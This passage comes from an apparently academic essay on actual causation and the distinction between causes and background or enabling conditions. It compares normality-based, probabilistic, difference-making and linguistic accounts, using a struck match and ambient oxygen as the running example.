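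Under the Halpern and Pearl definition, we show that something is a cause by finding a situation in which the candidate cause is different and the effect doesn't occur. Halpern and Hitchcock call this situation a witness, and add the requirement that it be at least as normal as what actually happened. This requirement reflects a finding by the psychologists Kahneman and Miller that people tend to imagine an event not happening by changing exceptional steps rather than routine ones.

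For the fire, the ordering is

(M = 0, O = 1, F = 0) ≽ (M = 1, O = 1, F = 1) ≻ (M = 1, O = 0, F = 0)

where ≽ means "at least as normal as" and ≻ means "more normal than". The middle situation is the actual one. The situation on the left, with oxygen but no strike, is the witness for the match. It is an ordinary room, so the strike counts as a cause. The situation on the right, with a strike but no oxygen, is the witness for the oxygen. It is less normal than what happened, so the oxygen does not count.

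The normality ordering does not change the equations, so it is still true that there would have been no fire without oxygen. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this counterfactual but deny that it is enough to make the oxygen a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock also give a guideline for building the ordering from facts about single variables. One situation is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and no variable has a less typical one. The value of F counts as typical when it follows from the equation. The table applies the guideline to the fire in four settings. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss the first two, and the others show what else the guideline implies.

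| Setting | Typical values | Is "no strike" as normal as what happened? | Is "no oxygen" as normal as what happened? | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A living room | no strike, oxygen | yes | no | strike |
| A laboratory chamber that staff keep free of oxygen | no strike, no oxygen | yes | yes | strike and oxygen |
| A factory chamber where a machine strikes matches without oxygen | strike, no oxygen | no | yes | oxygen |
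| A chapel where someone lights a candle every evening | strike, oxygen | no | no | neither |

The first three results fit what people would say. In the laboratory, oxygen is itself unusual, so a situation without it is more normal than the actual one. Jonathan Livengood objected that the match might still seem the main cause there, because the match changes while the oxygen is just present. Halpern and Hitchcock replied that someone who thinks so can take the chamber's state at some starting time as the default. If the oxygen was already there then, its presence counts as normal and the strike is again the only cause.

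The chapel result is harder to accept. The candle burns because someone lit it, and it is strange to say that nothing caused the flame merely because someone lights it every evening. An anonymous referee raised the general objection that a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never be a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that the equations already record what depends on what, and that the concept of actual causation is useful partly because it is selective. This fairly describes how investigators talk, but we also ask what causes ordinary events, and under the requirement the chapel flame has no cause.

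Besides excluding some candidates, they rank causes by the normality of their best witnesses, and this ranking handles the chapel better. If we drop the exclusion requirement and keep only the ranking, the oxygen still counts as a cause of the flame, but a poor one. Lighting the candle ranks higher because an unlit candle is much less abnormal than a chapel with no air.

The ranking also explains why remote causes seem weaker. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a lit match that ignites a cask of rum aboard a ship. The ship burns, its insurer suffers a large loss, and an unstable insurance executive kills himself. His death depends on the match only if several unusual conditions all hold: rum near the match, other flammable material near the rum, insurance with that particular company, and the executive's instability. For his death to depend on the insurer's loss, only his instability is needed.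 The loss therefore has a more normal witness than the match and ranks higher as a cause.

### Experiments with pens

People's judgements depend on norms, even when the equations are symmetric. Halpern and Hitchcock report an experiment that Knobe and Fraser published in 2008. Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both groups usually do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

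If the problem arises only when both people take a pen, its equation has the same form as the equation for the fire:

problem := professor takes a pen AND assistant takes a pen

Each participant rated one statement, either that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did, on a scale from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree). The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. Professors and assistants both usually take pens, so how often they do it can't easily explain the gap. The obvious explanation is that only the professor broke a rule.

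Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 with a scale from 1 to 7, and found a smaller but still statistically significant difference. They also tried a version in which the professor was allowed to take pens:

| | Professor breaks the rule | Professor is allowed to take pens |
|---|---|---|
| Professor caused the problem | 4.05 | 3.0 |
| Assistant caused the problem | 2.51 | 3.53 |

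On this scale, Knobe and Fraser's averages would be 6.2 and 2.8, so the difference fell from 3.4 points to about 1.5. The rule-breaking professor's average was barely above the neutral point of 4. The experiment is evidence that norms affect causal judgement, but it doesn't show that people generally agree the rule-breaker is the cause.

The assistant's ratings are more informative because their average rose by about a point when the professor was no longer breaking a rule, although nothing about the assistant had changed. This suggests that people compare the candidates with each other, as the ranking by best witnesses implies. When neither person broke a rule, both averages were below the neutral point, roughly as the strict requirement predicts for two normal actions. The result in the chapel may therefore be less at odds with ordinary judgement than it first appears.

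Other studies that Halpern and Hitchcock cite found similar effects with other kinds of norm. People are more likely to say that an action caused an outcome if they think the action was morally wrong. Alicke found that people are also more likely to say that a person caused a bad outcome if they have a low opinion of that person. Hitchcock and Knobe found that norms about how things are supposed to function also affect causal judgments.

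Lewis could still say that both people caused the receptionist's problem and that participants were only choosing whom to blame. The pen experiment is also an imperfect guide to the fire, because the oxygen neither breaks nor follows a rule. People take it for granted because rooms nearly always contain it.

### Which standard of normality?

Halpern and Hitchcock expect critics to object that norms would make causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. They accept that actual causation has all these features in their account. They hold that the equations are objective, and that actual causation is a specialised notion people use when they assign responsibility after the fact.

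McDonald objects in *Essential Structure for Causal Models* that if a department's policy on pens helps determine what caused the receptionist's problem, then causation depends partly on our minds and language. She also argues that a complete theory would have to say which norms matter and how to weigh them when they conflict.

Conflicts between norms are easy to find. Livengood asked about a neighbour who agrees to water someone's flowers but is known to be unreliable. He was supposed to water them, but nobody who knew him would have expected him to. If expectation sets the standard, people could avoid being causes by building a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would blame such a neighbour no less, but would assign some of the causation to the homeowner for choosing him. They leave the question to experiments and further argument.

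They defend a single ordering partly by arguing that people slide easily between what is usual and what is right. But they also show that this can do harm, as when schools forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as though the majority's habit were a rule for everyone. We may have to include this confusion in a theory that describes our causal judgements, but we should keep it out of a theory of which judgements are correct.

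Even without moral norms, whether the oxygen counts as a cause can depend on the standard we use for defaults. Suppose the laboratory's chamber leaks slowly and stays free of oxygen only because a pump runs constantly. If a default is the state that persists without interference, the chamber contains air by default, and the oxygen is a background condition. If a default is what the staff have reason to expect, the oxygen is abnormal and counts as a cause. Both standards make oxygen a background condition in the living room, so we can't use that example to choose between them.

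Hitchcock gives two more examples of how defaults shift. We ordinarily treat being alive as the default for a person, but a physiologist might treat death as the default, because staying alive takes constant work by many delicate systems. In a model of the Lazarus story, the default is that he stays dead unless Jesus intervenes.

Appealing to norms may also be circular. If the rule about the pens had been "don't cause problems", we couldn't know whether the professor had broken it until we knew whether he had caused the problem. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge this and assume that we can identify the relevant norms before judging what caused what. Hitchcock's description of defaults has a milder form of this problem, since it relies on what we expect when no causes intervene. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, concedes that no theory based on defaults is complete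 until it says independently which values are default.

The normality ordering can express nearly any opinion. Philosophers disagree about whether a neighbour who fails to water flowers in hot weather causes their death. Some say that omissions are never causes, some that they always are, some that they are causes of a secondary kind, and some that it depends on what the neighbour was supposed to do. Halpern and Hitchcock show that a suitable ordering can represent each view. This helps us state exactly where people disagree, but we can't use the formalism to determine who is right. The oxygen counts as a background condition only after someone has judged that airless rooms are abnormal.

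### Is the model at fault?

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer, in *Cause without Default* (2017), reject defaults and argue that the puzzling cases arise from badly chosen models. McDonald explains their approach with a story in which an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a king's coffee. A bodyguard has already put an antidote in it, as he does every morning, and the king survives. Let R be 1 if the assassin refrains, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and K be 1 if the king survives. Then

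K := R OR B

This equation has the same form as the one for two rocks that hit a window together. Unlike the rocks, the antidote does not seem to be a cause, because there was no poison for it to neutralise.

Blanchard and Schaffer say that the model leaves out essential structure, namely whether the antidote neutralises any poison. If we add a variable N for that, the equations become:

- N := B AND NOT R
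- K := R OR N

The antidote can now affect the king's survival only through N. Since the assassin refrained, N is 0 with or without the antidote, and the king survives either way. If we suppose that the assassin did poison the coffee, the antidote matters, but N changes from 0 to 1. The weaker path test doesn't allow this change because N is on the path, so the antidote is not a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock can also use normality to rule out the antidote as a cause, because the situation with poison and no antidote is incomparable in normality with the actual one. But although they defend normality, they concede that the extra variable is "arguably preferable".

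McDonald agrees with Blanchard and Schaffer's approach but thinks "essential structure" is too vague. If we recognise the essential variables only by checking whether the model gives the verdict we want, the theory explains nothing. She replaces the phrase with a principle she calls Evident Mediation, which depends on two ways a variable can lie between others.

A variable fully mediates between two others if it replaces the first in the equation for the second. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a window and nobody else is involved. Whether her rock hits the window fully mediates between her throw and the breaking, since the throw makes a difference only through the hit. A modeller can safely leave out the variable for the hit. A variable partially mediates if the first variable also stays in the equation for the second. N partially mediates between R and K, because R appears in the equations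 for both N and K.

Evident Mediation requires a model to include any variable that, if added by itself, would partially mediate between two variables already in the model and leave the model accurate. This requirement also explains why a model of the case where Suzy's rock reaches the window before Billy's needs a variable for whether Billy's rock hits. Philosophers had been adding that variable because it gave the right answer, and McDonald gives a reason to add it that doesn't depend on the answer.

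The principle helps less with stories like the tornado. McDonald discusses a variant in which the bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into the coffee. The assassin has an obligation to poison the king but doesn't want to kill him, so she adds the poison only because she sees that it is now safe. Adding N distinguishes this model from one of ordinary preemption, but the antidote still counts as a cause of the king's survival under the path test. The tornado story has the same structure, because the tornado both threatens Aunt Em and sends her to safety. McDonald thinks that calling the antidote a cause is not so bad, but she grants that theories with defaults have the advantage for anyone who disagrees.

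Gallow replies to Blanchard and Schaffer that nothing seems wrong with the models of the president and the tornado. They don't rely on far-fetched possibilities, since we can easily imagine that the tornado never came or that the house stayed up. They do simplify, but we can just as easily imagine that matters really are that simple, so we have little reason to distrust our judgements about the stories. One can also describe small networks of neurons that have exactly these equations without any simplification.

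Gallow's own work shows that defaults don't remove the need to choose variables well. In one story, Fozzie and Harry each have a switch, and a million dollars will burn if the switches end up misaligned. They start out misaligned, so Fozzie flips his to save the money. Harry, who wants to see it burn, flips his in response. Fozzie's flip doesn't seem to have caused the loss.

In a second story, Kermit and Miss Piggy each have a switch that activates a bomb, and the money burns if exactly one bomb is active. Kermit turns his on, so Miss Piggy, who would otherwise have turned hers on, does nothing. Kermit clearly caused the loss. But if we leave out the variable for Miss Piggy's bomb, the models of the two stories have the same equations, actual values and defaults. Gallow's procedure gives the right answer for Kermit only if we include that variable.

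Evident Mediation does not help distinguish the match from the oxygen. McDonald notes in a footnote that a mere background condition never has the role her principle concerns, because it does not depend on the candidate cause. Whether oxygen is present doesn't depend on whether someone strikes a match. The principle therefore doesn't require a model of the strike and the fire to include the oxygen, but it doesn't forbid including it either, and if we include it, the fire still depends on it.

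A modeller could still leave out the oxygen because nobody considers a living room without air a serious possibility. Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering rests on much the same judgement, but they include it explicitly in the model.

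## Can probabilities supply it?

People rarely strike matches, and rooms nearly always contain oxygen. A normality ordering uses this difference to rank situations by how normal they are. Pearl instead uses the frequencies directly to calculate how likely each factor is to be enough for a fire.

The probability of sufficiency (PS) of the match is

PS(M) = P(F would be 1 if M were 1, given M = 0 and F = 0)

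We take the situations with no strike and no fire and find the proportion in which a strike would have started a fire. The definition for oxygen is the same, with O in place of M.

The companion quantity, the probability of necessity, is how often there would have been no fire without the factor, among situations in which both occurred. Pearl finds this idea behind the tort law rule that a defendant pays if the damage would probably not have occurred but for the defendant's action. The probability of necessity is 1 for both the strike and the oxygen, so only sufficiency could distinguish them.

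### Abduction, action and prediction

Suppose that M and O are independent, with P(O = 1) = 0.99 and P(M = 1) = 0.01. Pearl's method has three steps, which for the match go as follows:

1. Abduction: We update the probabilities of the exogenous variables to fit the supposed facts. M = 0 tells us that U<sub>M</sub> = 0. It tells us nothing about U<sub>O</sub>, which is independent of it, and F = 0 adds nothing, because without a strike there is never a fire. The probability of oxygen stays at 0.99.
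2. Action: We replace M := U<sub>M</sub> with M := 1.
3. Prediction: We calculate the probability of fire in the changed model. There is now a fire whenever there is oxygen, so PS(M) = 0.99.

For the oxygen, we start from O = 0 and F = 0. The probability of a strike stays at 0.01. After we set O to 1, there is a fire whenever someone strikes the match, so PS(O) = 0.01.

Abduction changes nothing here, but it matters when the factors are linked. Pearl imagines that a single coin toss determines both whether there is oxygen and whether anyone strikes a match. Striking a match in a randomly chosen room would start a fire half the time. But if we know that nobody struck a match, we also know that the room had no oxygen, so a strike would have done nothing. The probability of sufficiency is therefore 0 for both the match and the oxygen. Similarly, betting on heads rather than tails doesn't improve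 a player's chances, but a player who has just won can conclude that the other bet would have lost.

Pearl's published derivation doesn't quite follow the definition. It conditions only on the absence of fire, which lets in rooms where someone struck a match but there was no oxygen. The updated probabilities are then

P(O = 1 given F = 0) = (0.99 × 0.99) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99

P(M = 1 given F = 0) = (0.01 × 0.01) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

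The second figure, which becomes the score for oxygen, is about a hundred times too small. Pearl then approximates it by the original P(M = 1), or 0.01. This is a poor approximation to the formula, but it happens to equal the value the definition gives. The match scores far higher than oxygen on either calculation.

With two independent fair coins, one for each factor, the discrepancy is visible in the published result:

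| | Score under the definition | Score if we condition only on F = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Match, in the example above | 0.99 | about 0.99 |
| Oxygen, in the example above | 0.01 | about 0.0001 |
| Either factor, with two fair coins | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Three of the four equally likely combinations involve no fire, and one of those three includes oxygen, which gives Pearl's 1/3. But in another of the three, someone has already struck the match. The definition excludes that case, so the answer for the match is 1/2. Pearl uses the gap between 1/3 and 1/2 to show that abduction matters. Under the definition, this example has no gap, though the single-coin example still shows that abduction matters.

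### Each factor's score is the other's frequency

When the two factors are independent, PS(M) equals P(O = 1) and PS(O) equals P(M = 1). Swapping the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 swaps the scores but leaves the equation F := M AND O unchanged, so the difference between the match and the oxygen comes entirely from their frequencies.

A factor's own rarity has no effect on its score. This gives odd results in two of the settings used earlier to test the normality ordering. In the table, "common" means a probability of 0.99 and "rare" a probability of 0.01.

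| Setting | Strike | Oxygen | PS of strike | PS of oxygen | Causes under the normality requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | rare | common | 0.99 | 0.01 | strike |
| Laboratory | rare | rare | 0.01 | 0.01 | strike and oxygen |
| Factory | common | rare | 0.01 | 0.99 | oxygen |
| Chapel | common | common | 0.99 | 0.99 | neither |

Hart and Honoré thought that oxygen leaking into the laboratory would be a cause of the fire. The rarity of oxygen there lowers the match's score but doesn't change the oxygen's, so the oxygen scores higher than the match only if strikes in the laboratory are more common than leaks. In the chapel, both factors score highly, which seems better than saying that nothing caused the flame, but their scores are equal.

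Causes that are usually present also pose a problem. Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, point out that people call sunlight a cause of skin cancer, although most people get plenty of sun and few develop the disease. If the cancer requires both sunlight and some rare susceptibility, sunlight has a low probability of sufficiency and the susceptibility has a high one. Sunlight is clearly still a cause, though we may well want to mention the susceptibility when explaining why one person fell ill and another didn't.

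A high probability of sufficiency also doesn't make something a cause. Suppose Billy's rock reaches the window just after Suzy's has broken it. In situations where Billy doesn't throw and the window stays whole, his throw would have broken it, so its probability of sufficiency is 1, even though it didn't break the window in this case. The probability of sufficiency can rank causes that another test has found, but it can't identify causes by itself.

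### Whose rooms?

The figure of 0.99 has to come from some collection of rooms or occasions, and different collections give different figures. Epidemiologists know this problem well. Kenneth Rothman calls each slice of his causal pies a component cause, and he counts enablers as components too. *Educational note*, an introduction to types of causes, quotes his 1976 definition, which covers anything that "initiates or permits" the sequence leading to the effect.

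Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain that the strength of a component's effect depends on how common its partners are in the population, the same pattern as in Pearl's scores. They illustrate it with yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. Two farmers attribute the trait to different causes, though the biology is the same on both farms. One keeps several strains, feeds them all yellow corn, sees the trait in only one strain, and considers it genetic. The other keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and attributes the trait to diet.

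Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet. They also give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years:

| | Doesn't drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

If the differences are all causal, 9 of the 12 cases among people who do both would not have occurred without smoking, and 8 of the 12 would not have occurred without alcohol. These shares, 75 percent and 67 percent, add up to more than 100 percent because some cases required both. By the same calculation, all the fires in the model are attributable to strikes, and all of them are also attributable to oxygen.

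Rothman and Greenland use a light switch to illustrate why people single out one component. The light also needs power, wiring and a working bulb, but the switch usually acts last, so we think of it as the cause until the bulb fails. If we chose the component that acts last, we would favour the match in the living room and the oxygen in the factory, but F := M AND O doesn't represent timing.

Cheng and Novick think that the context of a causal question determines the relevant population, which they call a focal set. Within that set, they take the proportion of cases with the effect when a factor is present and subtract the proportion when it is absent. Asking what caused a forest fire, for example, means comparing this occasion with others in the forest. Fires are more frequent when lightning strikes, so lightning is a cause. Oxygen is present on every occasion, so there are no cases without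 it to compare. They class it as an enabling condition because it varies with fire in other sets of events. Stones in the forest are irrelevant because they don't vary with fire in any set.

Their subtraction gives 0.99 for the strike and 0.01 for the oxygen in our rooms, the same as the probabilities of sufficiency. If every room has oxygen, both measures are undefined for it, since they need some cases without oxygen. Cheng and Novick use that undefined value to define an enabler. They defend the focal set partly on the practical ground that knowing forests contain oxygen doesn't help anyone predict the next fire.

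### The factor that actually varies

Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, argues that a distinction of this kind exists in the world and doesn't just reflect our interests. Waters writes about biology, where critics object to singling out genes when the rest of the cell is just as necessary.

According to Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, Waters calls X *the* actual difference maker for Y in a population if four conditions hold:

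- X causes Y, in James Woodward's sense.
- Y actually varies in the population.
- The relation between X and Y holds across the variation in other factors found there.
- The variation in X fully accounts for the variation in Y.

The last condition implies that no other factor could change Y by switching between values found in the population. If X accounts for only part of the variation, it is *an* actual difference maker. Causes that don't meet the conditions are only potential difference makers.

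*Interactive causes and causal selection* (Frühstückl, 2025) applies this to a box of matches. Some are struck and some aren't, but all are surrounded by oxygen, so striking is the actual difference maker and oxygen is only a potential one.

A small change to the population can overturn this result. Suppose that we put one unstruck match from the box in an airless jar. Oxygen now varies in the population, and taking it away from a struck match would prevent a flame, so striking is no longer *the* actual difference maker. Striking and oxygen are each *an* actual difference maker. By contrast, if the box holds many unstruck matches, the strike's probability of sufficiency only falls from 1 to slightly below 1. When there are several actual difference makers, Waters also considers how finely changes in each one control the effect. This would not single out the strike, since the amount of oxygen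 affects how fiercely a fire burns, while the strike mostly just starts it.

Weber objects that Waters's definition doesn't apply to a single event in isolation, which is a serious drawback if we want to know what caused a particular fire. Waters could reply that the special role of genes does depend on variation. But Weber notes that the precursors of red blood cells make only one protein, haemoglobin, and it still seems natural to describe the role of their genes in the usual way. Weber's own solution considers variation that "biologically normal" interventions could produce, so it again relies on a notion of what is normal.

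The choice of population is a further difficulty. Waters answers that this choice only specifies the effect we want to explain, and that the world then determines which factor makes the difference. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, agrees that the world determines the difference maker, but argues that choosing a population also limits which alternatives we consider for each cause. For example, a gene may account for all the differences in eye colour in a population of fruit flies. Lacking a certain protein would also change a fly's eyes, but we don't consider that alternative because every fly in the experiment has the protein. Similarly, each of the two poultry farmers has correctly identified the actual difference maker in one flock, but neither flock is a more correct choice of population.

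### Enabling and modifying

Frühstückl wants a distinction that also works in ecology, where it is often hard to say what a normal ecosystem would be, and so proposes looking at how causes interact. Z is an enabling factor for the effect of X on Y if X promotes Y at some values of Z and has no effect at others. Z is a modifying factor if it changes the size of X's effect or reverses it. For example, fertiliser may help plants in slightly acidic soil and harm them in strongly acidic or alkaline soil, so acidity is a modifying factor. Frühstückl holds that an explanation has to cite modifying factors but can leave enabling factors in the background.

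The main example is Spake and colleagues' study of giant bamboo spreading into Japanese forests. In bright, cool places, shade from native trees helps the bamboo establish itself by protecting it from too much light, but in warmer places dense shade hinders it. Cutting back the canopy could therefore hold back the bamboo in cool places and help it in warm ones. Someone who dismissed temperature as a background condition might recommend a treatment that helps the bamboo spread.

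The proposal works less well for the match and the oxygen. Frühstückl also states the distinction in probabilities. If an enabler is missing, the probability of the effect given X should equal its overall probability, and if a modifier is missing, it should be lower. In our model the overall probability of fire is 0.0099, and the probability given a strike without oxygen is 0. By this test the oxygen is a modifier, which is not what Frühstückl intends. We can repair the test by comparing rooms without oxygen, some with a strike and some without. The probability of fire is 0 in both cases, so the oxygen is now an enabler. But the strike is then an enabler too, because without a strike, adding oxygen makes no difference either.

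To break the apparent symmetry between the match and the oxygen, Frühstückl points out that a fire in air doesn't need a struck match. Lightning or a magnifying glass could start it, and oxygen enables all of these. We could write this as F := (M OR L) AND O, with L for lightning, which would give the match and the oxygen different places in the equation. But hydrogen can burn in chlorine, as Frühstückl acknowledges, so a modeller could equally write F := M AND (O OR C), with C for chlorine. Frühstückl answers that enabling is a relation between causes within one mechanism, so it doesn't matter that other mechanisms can do without oxygen. This reasoning also implies that alternatives to the match shouldn't matter if they belong to other mechanisms.

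Frühstückl accepts that oxygen can have both roles. Below a certain concentration nothing burns, and above it more oxygen makes the fire burn hotter and faster. Under the two rules, an explanation of why there was a fire at all can leave out the oxygen, but an explanation of why it burned so fiercely may have to include how much oxygen there was.

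## Can "cause" and "enable" be given separate definitions?

Tests of actual causation define a single relation, so they can only count the oxygen as a cause or not. Some psychologists and linguists instead define "cause" and "enable" separately, and several of them use structural equation models to do so. If this works, the models may already be able to represent the difference between the match and the oxygen, and philosophers may have overlooked it because they were looking only for causes.

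Sloman, Barbey and Hotaling (2009), in *A causal model theory of the meaning of cause, enable, and prevent*, make the most direct proposal. Beller and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Causation, Meaning, and Communication*, summarise it with two equations:

- A causes B: B := A
- A enables B: B := A AND X

X is an accessory variable, meaning some further factor that B also needs.

The definition of "enable" seems to fit the oxygen. In F := O AND M, the match is the accessory, so the oxygen enables the fire. But the equation can also be written F := M AND O, which makes the oxygen the accessory, so the match enables the fire too. For the match to cause the fire, the equation would have to be F := M, and a variable can have only one equation in a model. The match therefore counts as a cause only if someone first removes the oxygen from the equation. In a house, removing it does no harm, because F :=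 M is right whenever anyone strikes a match. But in a factory chamber where a machine strikes matches all day, F := O is just as accurate, and under that equation the oxygen causes the fire.

The match and the oxygen are interchangeable in the model, so any definition of enabling that uses only the equations and the variables' actual values will apply to both or to neither.

In words, Sloman and colleagues put the theory a little differently. "A causes B" expresses the belief that the model contains a link from A to B. "A enables B" implies such a link too, and also that A represents a category of events necessary for B and that B has an alternative cause. In the fire model the match and the oxygen both meet all these conditions. The mention of categories suggests a way to separate them, though, since fires in general need oxygen but don't need matches. If we add lightning, L, the equation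 becomes

F := (M OR L) AND O

Now only the oxygen is necessary, so only it enables the fire. But we can distinguish the two this way only because we gave the match a substitute. If we gave the oxygen a substitute instead, such as Frühstückl's chlorine, the match would be the enabler.

### Necessary or sufficient?

*Sufficiency causatives* (Lauer and Nadathur, 2018) argues that "cause" asserts causal necessity and "make" asserts causal sufficiency, and defines both in structural causal models. By these definitions, the strike and the oxygen both caused the fire, because both were necessary. Each was also sufficient if we assume that the other was present, but not if we leave that open.

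Linguists also want to explain why "caused to die" differs from "killed". In an example that Beller and Gerstenberg take from Katz, a gunsmith repairs a sheriff's gun badly, the gun fails in a duel, and an outlaw shoots the sheriff dead. The gunsmith caused the sheriff to die, but only the outlaw killed him. Baglini and Bar-Asher Siegal (*Modelling linguistic causation*, 2025) explain such differences by asking whether a factor belongs to a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect. This may well be right about killing, but it doesn't separate the match from the oxygen, because both belong to the same sufficient set.

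Under a stricter notion of sufficiency, neither M nor O alone is a cause. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (Miao, 2023) defines causation as functional determination, meaning the cause fixes the effect through a function that holds in every situation the model allows. M and O fix F only together, which is close to Mill's view.

To separate actual causes from background conditions, Miao adds components to the theory, including a contrast with an alternative situation. As with Schaffer's contrasts, the factor this picks out depends on the alternative we choose. Without a contrast, functions can exclude factors that make no difference. In one of Miao's examples, a light switch controls a light but has no effect on the television. Oxygen does make a difference to the fire, so functions alone don't exclude it.

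### Sets of possibilities

Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird (2001), in *Naive causality*, do without equations. They think that people understand a causal claim by considering which combinations of events it allows:

| Combination | "A will cause B" | "A will allow B" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | possible | possible |
| A without B | impossible | possible |
| B without A | possible | impossible |
| neither | possible | possible |

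On this theory a cause is sufficient but need not be necessary, and an enabler is necessary but need not be sufficient. Lauer and Nadathur, by contrast, tie "cause" to necessity. (Strictly, Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird think "allow" is compatible with all four combinations. We rule out B without A because a speaker would have little reason to mention A otherwise.)

In their main example, a spark ignites a combustible vapour, and the explosion needs both. The example has the same structure as the match and the oxygen, and they agree that the two roles "are equivalent". In the table's terms, the match allows the fire, because there can be a strike without a fire but not a fire without a strike. The oxygen allows the fire for the same reason.

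They then change the circumstances by supposing that a petrol tank may or may not contain vapour, and that a naked flame would ignite the vapour just as a spark would. An explosion can now happen without a spark but not without vapour, so they conclude that the vapour allows the explosion and that, given the vapour, the spark causes it. In another story, an induction coil produces sparks inside a canister, and either vapour or gunpowder would explode if a spark occurred. The roles are then reversed, and the spark is the enabler.

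These stories show that a factor can be an enabler without being more common or more normal than the cause. But the difference between the factors again comes from giving one of them a substitute. The result also depends on the words "given the vapour". If we take the spark as given instead, there is an explosion exactly when there is vapour, so by the same definitions the vapour is the cause. To get the intended result, we have to consider the vapour in all circumstances and the spark only in those where vapour is present.

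### Sunlight and fertiliser

Cheng and Novick's 1991 experiments tested whether people can recognise causes and enabling conditions in descriptions without causal words. According to Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird, people could, but the enabling conditions in those descriptions were always constant while the causes varied. Participants might therefore have been identifying whatever varied as the cause.

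Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird wrote new descriptions in which neither factor was constant. In one, given good sunlight, poor flowers grow remarkably well if someone uses a certain fertiliser on them, but without good sunlight they don't grow well even with the fertiliser. Here sunlight is the enabling condition and fertiliser is the cause. A matching description swapped the roles. Twenty Princeton undergraduates learned that a cause brings an event about and an enabling condition makes it possible, then each read eight such descriptions and two fillers. They identified both the cause and the enabling condition correctly on 85 percent of trials, and every student was right more often than not.

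The result is good evidence that people can distinguish causes from enablers without relying on what is normal, since sunlight was the enabler in one description and the cause in the other. It is weaker evidence that they were working from sets of possibilities. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird varied which factor came first, but the word "given" went with the enabling condition in all four versions of the flower story, so a student could have done well just by noticing that word.

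The flower story also leaves open whether the flowers might grow well without the fertiliser, and the theory needs this possibility to tell the two factors apart. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird point out that if we replace the fertiliser with water, everyone knows the flowers can't grow well without it. They expect people to treat sunlight and water as joint causes. The equation F := M AND O is like the water case.

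Other experiments confirm that "cause" and "allow" mean different things to people. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird asked students to list what would be possible and impossible if each kind of claim were true. The answers fitted the theory well for "cause" but less well for "allow", because students often gave "allow" a stronger meaning than the theory predicts.

*Causal reasoning with mental models* (Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird, 2014) reviews two further findings. When participants were told that eating protein will cause a woman to gain weight, and that she will eat protein, most concluded that she would gain weight. When "allow" replaced "cause", most did not. People are also more likely to treat someone who loses weight without following a diet as a counterexample to "the diet enables weight loss" than to "the diet causes weight loss". The experimenters chose the verb in these studies,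 so the results show how people reason from each word but not which word they would use for the oxygen.

### Causing as a stronger kind of enabling

Most of these theories treat "cause" and "enable" as mutually exclusive. Beller and Gerstenberg think that whatever causes an effect also enables it, just as "all of the cups are full" implies that some are. We say "enabled" when the stronger word, "caused", would be wrong, so listeners infer that the factor was not a cause.

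They tested this with ten sentence frames, such as "The dry weather ___ the wild fire", which earlier participants had found acceptable with each verb. In one experiment, 53 people rated sentences that asserted one verb and denied another. In a second, 51 people rated sentences that used "in fact" to move from one verb to another. Both used a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant "definitely acceptable".

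| Form of sentence | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A enabled B, but it didn't cause it | 4.75 |
| A caused B, but it didn't enable it | 2.98 |
| A enabled B, in fact it caused it | 5.28 |
| A caused B, in fact it enabled it | 4.18 |

If causing excluded enabling, the second sentence should sound fine and the third should sound wrong. Participants tended to judge the opposite. They rated the fourth sentence higher than Beller and Gerstenberg predicted, perhaps because repeating something weaker is only unhelpful, while the second sentence is a contradiction on Beller and Gerstenberg's view. Participants also varied a good deal, so some may use the words differently.

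If this is right, the strike and the oxygen both enabled the fire, and we need to know what more it takes to be a cause. Beller and Gerstenberg's definitions use three ideas:

- A whether-cause is something that passes the but-for test.
- A how-cause is something that, if slightly different, would have changed exactly when or where the effect happened.
- A sufficient cause is something that would have made the difference even with the alternative causes removed.

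A factor affected the outcome if it was a whether-cause, a how-cause, or a sufficient cause. It enabled the outcome if it was a whether-cause or a sufficient cause. It caused the outcome only if it both enabled it and was a how-cause. Two softer conditions make "caused" more fitting: the factor was moving at the start, and nothing else touched the target.

Beller and Gerstenberg built the model for animations of colliding balls, where it clearly distinguishes "caused" from "enabled". If ball A hits a stationary ball B and sends it through a gate, A caused B to go through. If A only knocks a box out of B's path, A enabled B to go through, because a small change in A's starting position would not have altered when or where B passed the gate. In later experiments, participants chose verbs for such animations or guessed the animation from the verb. The model predicted their responses better than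 two simplified versions did.

Pulling a wet blanket off some firewood would be an enabler of the second sort. Oxygen is different because it takes part in the burning, and a slight change in its concentration would change how the fire develops. Oxygen therefore seems to be a how-cause as well as a whether-cause, and so does the strike. Both also reach the fuel, so contact with it doesn't distinguish them. The remaining difference is that the match moves while the air in the room is more or less still, which slightly favors "caused" for the match. If air rushed into a chamber where a match head was already hot, movement would favor the oxygen instead. Movement at least doesn't depend on anyone's norms, but F := M AND O doesn't record it.

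### Enabling someone to act

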